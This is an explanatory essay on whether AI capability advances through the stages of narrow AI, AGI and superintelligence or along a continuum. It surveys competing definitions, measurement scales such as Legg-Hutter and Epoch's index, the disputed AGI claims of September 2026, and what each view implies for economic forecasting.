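# Does AI capability advance in stages or along a continuum, and what follows for economic analysis?

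## What do the three terms mean, and what is in dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as proving a theorem or planning a delivery route. People who write about its future usually sort these systems into three kinds. Narrow AI can do one task or a small set of related tasks well. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most kinds of cognitive work. Superintelligence far exceeds people in nearly all domains.

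On the stage view, the three terms name distinct levels that AI passes through, with a break between one and the next, either in what the systems can do or in their effects on the world. On the continuum view, capability rises gradually, and any dividing line is a convention, like eighteen for adulthood. The choice matters in economics because it determines whether a forecaster looks for the year of an event or a rate of change.

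### One case of each

The usual example of narrow AI is a chess computer. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue became the first machine to win a game against a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, under regular time controls, though Kasparov won the match 4–2. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007) put Deep Blue in the same class as a Stanford car that had won a driverless-vehicle contest, because each did one thing very intelligently but had no understanding of context. Narrow systems can be extremely strong. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, do not count it as an artificial superintelligence (ASI) because its strength lies in a single domain.

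Examples of AGI are imaginary, or at least disputed. Goertzel's is a newcomer to a foreign country who picks up the language and customs without a manual. An AGI should be able to do the same, and to learn a game from examples by working out the rules itself. Sources disagree about how capable it has to be. Genewein and colleagues ask for roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets a far higher bar for "full" AGI. It describes the ten most capable people you know of combined into one who speaks 100 languages, never tires, and works for less than the minimum wage. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be past AGI and partway to superintelligence. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about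 a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

They describe superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole research field. The experts would have ten years to work on one problem with the tools of 2010, and the system would need a tenth of that time or less. The tools are limited to those of 2010 because experts with no such limit could first build a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem.

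Today's general-purpose models do not fit neatly into these three levels. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) adopts the levels and reports that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow. That is hard to reconcile with the definition of narrow AI, because such models now do more than "a small family of tasks". Genewein and colleagues list among the recent feats of frontier AI a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. They call current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

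### Where the terms came from

The three terms come from separate arguments and were not designed as successive stages. The idea behind the highest one is older than the names of the other two. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the idea therefore included a break in progress from the start.

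"Strong AI" and "weak AI" come from a separate debate about whether a computer can have a mind, though people often confuse them with AGI and narrow AI. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) defined weak AI as the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, and strong AI as the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching symbols to symbols. By following the rules, he produces answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, yet he argued that he would still understand no Chinese. A ranking by capability would place him level with the native speaker, so Searle's distinction cannot be a ranking by capability. Usage has since shifted, and *Keep the Future Human* gives "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI. Economists can leave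 open whether a system has a mind, because output depends on what the system does.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve wherever industry or an army would otherwise need a human intelligence. He did not require them to be conscious, only able to replace people in work such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. This definition is already close to how an economist would put it.

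The term spread only after other people had reinvented it. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI" and asked friends for something less controversial. Shane Legg, who later co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for much the same thing, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel adopted "narrow AI" but not "strong AI", partly because Searle had given "strong AI" a different meaning and partly because its antonym, "weak", seemed too dismissive a word for Deep Blue. The book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, cautions that human intelligence is itself not very general, a point often missing from later discussion. For example, most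 people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is put in a familiar social setting.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "superintelligence", mainly through his 2014 book of that name. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had already defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom compares the machine with the best individuals, whereas Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large organisations as well.

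### Four claims inside one word

Someone who calls AI capability a continuum may mean that it comes in degrees, that it lies on a single dimension, that it rises smoothly over time, or that its economic effects are smooth. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

The claim that capability comes in degrees is the easiest to accept. Genewein and colleagues rely on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Another system could always score slightly higher or lower on such a measure, so they see no need to fix exactly where AGI or superintelligence begins. But this gives little reason to abandon stages. Height also comes in degrees, yet a person either can or cannot reach the top shelf. *Keep the Future Human* defends named levels on similar grounds, saying that they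 are reductive but mark thresholds that matter for AI's effects on society.

The claim that capability has a single dimension is much stronger. Goertzel separates how general an intelligence is from how intelligent it is, which gives two axes. Bostrom's 2014 book, summarized in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, describes three forms of superintelligence. One does what a person does, only faster, another consists of many smaller intellects working together, and the third can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. It is not obvious how to rank these, since each is especially good at different tasks. Genewein and colleagues also grant that real systems may have jagged capability profiles, above people on some tasks and below them on others, even if the theoretical score is one number. If the profile is jagged enough, there is no particular day on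 which AI reaches human level.

The claim that AI capability advances smoothly over time is a claim about history. A discontinuity would contradict it, meaning an advance much larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. Progress can be fast and still be smooth. O'Neill and colleagues cite a doubling roughly every seven months in the difficulty of the tasks that AI models can complete. Steady doubling at that rate more than triples the difficulty each year without any discontinuity. Steady progress also does not have to lead towards generality. Goertzel argued in 2007 that four or five decades of work on narrow AI had contributed surprisingly little to general AI, and that programs like Deep Blue were not stepping stones to it.

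Smooth economic effects depend on firms, workers and laws as much as on machines. Suppose the error rate of a tax-preparation firm's software falls by one percentage point every six months, and the firm's insurer covers returns that no person has checked only if the rate is 2 percent or lower. The firm employs all its reviewers when the rate is 3 percent and none six months later, when it reaches 2 percent. The software improved by degrees and at a steady pace, but its effect on employment was not smooth. One could also doubt that capability varies along a single dimension, since software that prepares returns accurately might be useless at calming an anxious client.

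Published authors also mix these claims. Gubrud expected AI to develop through varied forms, "bypassing human equivalence", with no moment of parity, yet predicted an upheaval in which wage labour would disappear. Genewein and colleagues define AGI and superintelligence as far apart, but they doubt that the arrival of AGI would bring a single transformative step change. They think a series of transformative changes may be a better description.

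Some definitions of AGI do not separate capability from its effects. *AGI*, a briefing by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires world economic growth of 10 percent a year. Under the growth definition, "AGI will speed up growth" is true by definition, so no observation could count against it.

### The economic vocabulary

Economists who study AI mostly start from the task, a single piece of work such as entering the figures on a tax return. A job is a bundle of tasks. Automation happens when a machine takes over a task that a person used to do. It need not end the job, since an accountant who no longer enters figures may spend the time advising clients. Productivity is output per unit of input, most often per hour of work. If ten accountants used to finish 1,000 returns a month and now finish 1,500 in the same hours, their productivity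 has risen by half.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Suppose the price of software falls by 10 percent relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use roughly 5 percent more software per hour of labour. Since the price fell by more than the quantity rose, software's share of total spending falls. With an elasticity of 2, firms use roughly 20 percent more, and software's share rises. With an elasticity of exactly one, the share does not change. When the elasticity is below one, the inputs are poor substitutes for each other, so whichever is scarce limits output. A task or input that limits output in this way is called a bottleneck.

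Across a whole country, that split gives the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and other property. Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share drops from 60 to 40 percent, workers' total income rises from 60 to 80.

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. An economy doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent growth and in about seven at 10 percent. A technology that gives an economy a one-off gain of 10 percent over a decade adds a little under one percentage point to growth in each of those years and nothing after that. In explosive growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

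### A date or a rising variable

*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, begins with the prediction, increasingly shared by leading AI laboratories and researchers, that systems able to match or exceed human cognition across virtually all domains may emerge within the coming decade. This prediction could lead an economist to model the arrival of AGI as an event, with an economy before it and another after it, a probability for each possible date, and perhaps people who save or retrain in anticipation.

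The framing can raise questions that people can put off when they analyze progress as gradual. Tom Cunningham (2026) admitted in *Taking AGI Literally* to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without ever really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything humans can. Cunningham answered that this might happen and that, if it did, "things would go bananas".

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) instead models AI as automating a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030, so it needs no arrival date. Each path for AI capabilities yields a path for GDP, wages, the labour share and unemployment. The paper presents modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, and in the modest one AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Anton Korinek co-wrote both works, so an economist evidently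 does not have to commit to one approach.

Either choice can mislead. A model built around a date may omit the years before it, even though the tax reviewers could lose their jobs during that time. A model with a rising variable uses numbers from years when AI did a small share of the work, and those numbers may be a poor guide to an economy in which people have almost no tasks left.

The same difficulty affects how one reads published forecasts. O'Neill and colleagues compare five scenarios for world GDP per person, from modest growth to an intelligence explosion and, at worst, human extinction. They attribute the spread largely to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists do not. But they also note that the low forecasts assume slow adoption and limited demand will hold back the gains. A low forecast may therefore reflect doubt about what AI will be able to do or about how quickly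 an economy can put it to use, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

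## Is there a clear point at which AI becomes general?

An economist who treats the arrival of AGI as an event needs a way to tell whether it has happened. In September 2026, two prominent executives said it had. Whether they were right depends on the threshold used, and researchers have proposed quite different ones.

### A grid of skill and breadth

The best-known scheme, Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), places systems on two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the scheme to the industry levels for self-driving cars.

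Level 0 on the performance axis is no AI. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system is better than everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), give the Go program AlphaGo as an example of Virtuoso narrow AI. The chatbots of about 2024 were only Emerging AGI on this scale, because they could attempt almost anything but were worse than the median skilled person in most domains.

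The grid replaces the question "Is it AGI?" with "Which level of AGI is it?" *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on how to judge claims about AGI, credits the grid with making it harder to move the goalposts. The paper also notes that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the tests behind them.

The thresholds between levels are still imprecise. To count as Competent AGI, a system has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on "most" tasks. Suppose a system beats the median skilled adult on 55 tasks out of 100 this year and on 80 next year. It becomes Competent AGI this year if "most" means more than half, but not until next year if "most" means at least four-fifths.

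According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected instead that the grid has many levels of performance but treats generality as a yes-or-no property, so they proposed five degrees of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had already added a "broad" column between the narrow and general ones. If generality also comes in degrees, then the point at which a system counts as "general" is as much a convention as the point at which it counts as "competent".

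### Tests borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with a single score based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results. The score covers ten abilities, each worth ten points, and an AI that scores 100 counts as AGI.

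| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

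The totals depend heavily on the equal weights. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics. If those three abilities made up 60 percent of the total instead of 30, with the other seven sharing the rest equally, its score would be 74. If memory storage made up 30 percent instead of 10, its score would be 44. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system unable to store memories could score 90, even though this kind of amnesia would severely limit its use. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

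*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a second Google DeepMind framework. Its ten faculties differ somewhat from the ten parts of Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, and include attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. An evaluator gives the AI a wide range of unpublished tasks for each faculty. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. The evaluator calculates the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms on each faculty, but does not combine the results into a total score.

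According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that falls below the human median on even one of ten faculties will probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten should do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from that result. Their example profiles are of invented systems. They consider the existing tests too patchy to score real ones, particularly for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

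If a system had to pass a test of every faculty to count as AGI, AGI would arrive on the day the last weakness disappeared. By then, the system might have been far better than people at everything else for years. Most tasks would not change that day, but work that depended on the missing faculty could change a great deal.

The frameworks also differ in whom they compare machines with. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, whereas Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For translation from Finnish to Portuguese, the median skilled adult is a working translator, but the median adult in a representative sample cannot translate a sentence, so even a crude phrasebook program would do better. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define anything because people differ too much in ability, schooling and access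 to tools. That seems too strong, since an evaluator can name a comparison group, as Burnell and colleagues do. But the date of AGI then depends on which group the evaluator chooses.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic rather than psychological terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is harder to apply than it seems, although it looks like the natural one for an economist.

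The value of work depends on prices, which AI changes. Suppose translators earn 2 percent of a country's wages, and software then takes over all their work at a hundredth of the cost. If people order no more translation than before, AI does 2 percent of the country's valuable work at the old prices and about 0.02 percent at the new ones. A system could take over one occupation after another without ever doing "most" of the valuable work at current prices, because the work left to people would be the expensive part. A forecaster can avoid this problem by using the jobs and wages of a fixed base year, but the charter's definition doesn't specify one.

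It also leaves open whether physical work counts. METR's working definition excludes physical work and requires AI to automate the vast majority of other work at an expert level, including complex projects that take months. Hendrycks and colleagues object to using money as a measure at all, pointing out that the iPhone has earned billions and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent.

### Two marks on a continuum

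Genewein and colleagues assume that intelligence is a continuum but still use the names of stages. Their AGI performs at the level of the median human, which corresponds to Competent AGI on the DeepMind grid. Their superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts, which is well above the grid's top level, where a system only has to outperform individuals. They chose such a high standard partly to avoid having to separate individuals from groups, since one superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

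They use "clear step change" to mean that superintelligence is far above AGI, although the phrase sounds like the stage view. A system could cover the distance gradually, and one of the four routes they discuss is to keep enlarging AGI. The others are new kinds of AI design, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves itself.

The suggestion that society may face a series of transformative changes instead of a single step depends on AI progress continuing past human level. If it does, breakthroughs would continue in one field after another, and the arrival of AGI would be one of many such changes.

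Falling costs could also spread AI's economic effects over time, even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in five years and just under $1,000 in ten, if the trend holds that long, which it may not. A government could afford the job at the start, a mid-sized firm some years later, and a household later still. The date on which a system can first do something may therefore be a poor guide to when the economy changes.

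### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and that it "might be about this model". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on X that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that investors didn't care about the announcement.

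It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. Fridman's test was whether an AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). In September Huang gave no test, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

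The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, then tried to check the claim. Its report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Some scores were very high, such as 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Others were middling, such as 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

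These numbers could not establish whether Astra was AGI. Neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or a threshold, and the AGI Society found no generally accepted test. Nobody had tried some of the proposed tests on Astra. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the report had evidence only from earlier GPT models. OpenAI's most striking result of the month, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra formalized and verified it. Astra scored up to 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but even the organisation behind the test warned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

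More testing would fill some of these gaps. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the Australian publication Information Age that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, which is a testable prediction. Walsh also doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in its name.

More testing would not settle other disagreements. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could take on an open-ended range of tasks. The researcher Joscha Bach thinks that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet first. Musser, who interviewed both for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), concluded that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has yet to arrive by others. A higher score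 for Astra would change neither man's mind, because Agüera y Arcas is judging the range of what a system can do and Bach is judging how efficiently it learns.

### What a blurred border proves

Even if everyone agreed on one definition, its boundary might still be blurred. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it "hasn't played out like that at all". He thought most people's threshold would fall somewhere around Astra, the model before it or the one after it.

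Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the word applies however much one knows. As *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox* (2017) explains, one can know a person's height very precisely and still not know whether to call that person tall. Vague words give rise to an old puzzle. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain, which is not a heap.

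The same argument applies to AI. Imagine a long row of systems, each slightly better than the one before, that starts with Deep Blue and ends with a system that does all cognitive work as well as the best people. Deep Blue is not AGI. If a tiny improvement can never turn a system that is not AGI into one that is, then the second system isn't AGI either, nor is any system after it. But the last system plainly is AGI. The same reasoning, applied backward from the last system, would imply that Deep Blue is AGI too.

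An argument that leads to both conclusions must have a faulty step, and the step most often blamed is the assumption about tiny improvements. *Rough concepts* (2019) calls this assumption the tolerance principle and describes a logic that keeps it by separating a strict standard of truth from a tolerant one. Roughly, a system counts as AGI on the strict standard if all its near neighbours in the row are AGI too, and on the tolerant standard if at least one of them is. Borderline systems meet only the tolerant standard. People who hold continuum views sometimes go from "nobody can say exactly where AGI begins" to "AGI is no different from what we have now". This is a mistake, because the two ends of the row remain different on any of these accounts.

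The lack of a clear threshold does undermine claims that need an exact date. Suppose an economist compares growth in the two years before AGI with growth in the two years after. Agüera y Arcas and a co-author announced the arrival of AGI in a 2023 essay, and Brockman did so in September 2026. Choosing one date over the other shifts the comparison by about three years, which is longer than either period being compared. The claim that growth will jump in the year AGI arrives is therefore almost untestable, because someone can usually find a definition that puts the arrival next to whatever jump occurs. Economists can still test the claim that growth will be much faster once machines can do nearly all cognitive work than it was when they could do almost none, because those two points are far enough apart that a few years of uncertainty don't matter.

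People who need a date for when AI becomes general tend to define "general" with a number. A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, uses $100 billion in profit. Accountants could agree on when a company had reached that figure, but reaching it would be little evidence that the company's AI was general.

### Is the term empty?

Some critics think AGI has a deeper problem than an unclear threshold. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that its definition varies to suit whoever is trying to build it, and that the promise of AGI helps companies attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability.

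September's events support part of this. Huang sells the chips used to train Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had himself recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that people at his company talk more about a "continuous ramp" of superintelligence. Walsh agreed about the marketing but added that the term matters to OpenAI because the company has to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

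But a term used to sell things can still have a meaning. Inspectors can check whether a farm is "organic", for example, once someone has written down the rules. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It describes AGI to decision-makers as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications, and mainly uses the term to mean general capability at the human level. One of these concepts, "high-level machine intelligence", requires a system to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. "Most" and "typical" leave room for argument, but the definition is precise enough to exclude a chess computer and to show why a government should be thinking about jobs.

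Hanna and Bender's criticism does hold against forecasts that don't define AGI. If someone predicts "AGI by 2030" without a definition, Agüera y Arcas would say the prediction came true years ago, while Bach might look at the same machine in 2030 and still call the prediction false.

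## Can AI capability be measured on a single scale?

Forecasters who give up on predicting a date for AGI usually plot capability over time instead, which requires a scale. Theorists have defined a scale that covers every task a computer could generate, but nobody can compute where a system falls on it. Statisticians have built a cruder scale from test scores.

### A scale from theory

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started by defining an agent's intelligence as the degree to which it can reach its goals in many different environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a program or a person. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it guesses right. Chess and almost any other problem can be described in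 the same way.

They turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Υ(π) is the agent's score. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can't exceed 1. The sum includes every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.

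Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

The weights explain why a chess computer gets a poor score. Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game with a complexity of 3 bits and chess with a complexity of 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. A program that earns the full reward at chess and nothing at the guessing game would score about 0.001. A crude learner that earns half the reward at the guessing game and nothing at chess would score about 0.06, roughly 60 times as much. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off.

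Nobody can compute the score, because nobody can compute K. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require checking what every shorter program produces, but some of those programs never stop, and there is no general method for identifying which ones. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated the score by sampling. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, threw out those that ran too long, let learning agents interact with the rest, and averaged the rewards.

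The estimate depends on the language because K is the length of a program in a particular language. Switching languages can change that length by a fixed number of bits, and a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, called the measure "entirely subjective" because it depends on this choice. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the few at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

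The theory therefore gives a different continuum for each choice of language. Genewein and colleagues take their idea of a continuum of intelligence from this measure but say they do not use the measure literally. They also point out that the score rises smoothly with computing power only for ideal algorithms.

### A scale from test scores

The practical scale starts from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful for comparing models only for a while. Two weak models may both score zero although one is much better than the other, and two strong ones may both score 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining many benchmarks into a single scale that covers a wider range of ability. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

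The method gives each AI model one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a steepness α, which is high if a small gain in capability brings a large gain in score. The formula that connects them is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where puzzles and players can be rated on the same scale.

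Suppose α is 1 and two models score 88 and 27 percent on the same benchmark. On the logistic curve, a score of 88 percent corresponds to a capability 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 27 percent to a capability 1 unit below it, so the models are 3 units apart. If α were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

Suppose the stronger model also scores 50 percent on a harder benchmark, again with α at 1. The harder benchmark's difficulty then equals that model's capability. A third model that took only the harder benchmark and scored 73 percent is one unit above the stronger model. It is therefore four units above the weaker model, even though it and the weaker model never took the same test.

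Ho and colleagues had to estimate every C, D and α at once. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. About four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They then used a computer to find the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

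Many sets of capabilities (C) and difficulties (D) fit equally well, because adding the same amount to every C and D changes no predicted score. Multiplying every C and D by the same positive number also changes nothing if every steepness is divided by that number. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. These estimates don't show what percentage more capable GPT-5 is. Its number is 66 percent higher than GPT-4's, but adding 10 to every C and D would fit just as well and make it 9 percent higher.

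### One factor behind many tests

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case", but it is closer to the truth than one might expect. If models that are good at coding also tend to be good at algebra and general knowledge, a single number per model can reproduce most of their scores. Psychologists found the same pattern in people about a century ago and named what the scores on different tests had in common the general factor, or g.

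AI models that do well on one benchmark strongly tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu 2026) found that one factor accounts for 79 percent of the variation among 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. These two results are not independent, because both studies took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis.

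*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) estimates that a single general factor explains 90 percent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, compared with 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's test scores, but it covers only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports almost no correlation between a coding test and a test of general knowledge, though some of its correlations use data from as few as five models.

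AI capability may look more one-dimensional than human ability partly because the models being compared come from different years. Shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged 4 to 14, because both increase with age, but hardly correlated among children who are all 10. Newer AI models are likewise better than older ones at nearly everything, and Zhu found that release date alone explains about half the variation in the general factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The sample was too small to estimate the drop precisely, or even to rule out no drop at all. Still, a single number is probably more reliable for comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 than for comparing two rival models released in the same month.

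The remaining variation also has a pattern, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names after Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues had noticed that several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

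### Uneven profiles

AI models look much more uneven than people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question and at least one model had failed it.

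The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then required a model to answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. By this standard, the five models' average fell to 85.8 percent. If a model that is right 97 percent of the time made mistakes at random, it would get all 16 right about 61 percent of the time. The actual figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, 73 percent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception.

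The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the models. Individual people got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, below the best models' score, and nobody asked them the same question four times.

Its more revealing finding is that people and models tend to find different things hard. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning, at 76 and 77 percent, and best on vision, at 84 percent. Models got 98 percent in mathematics and 83 percent in vision. Across 19 finer categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse in the categories where people did better. The absolute scores are not comparable, because the two groups answered different sets of questions and the questions had been picked to trip up models. But the five models used in writing the questions showed the same order of difficulty on the full set that people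 answered.

This is a serious problem for marking "human level" on the index. The formula gives each benchmark the same difficulty for everyone who takes it. If counting objects in a photograph is easier than logical deduction for people but harder for models, no pair of difficulties fits both groups. The index can rank AI models against each other fairly well, but a person has no natural place on it. An economist who wants to know which jobs AI will take first needs to measure at least a few skills separately, since a proofreader and a warehouse inspector depend on different ones.

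Neither the human nor the AI capability profile is inherently smooth. Lewis (2026) illustrates this in *General capability* with an imagined bat scientist's report on human beings: "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

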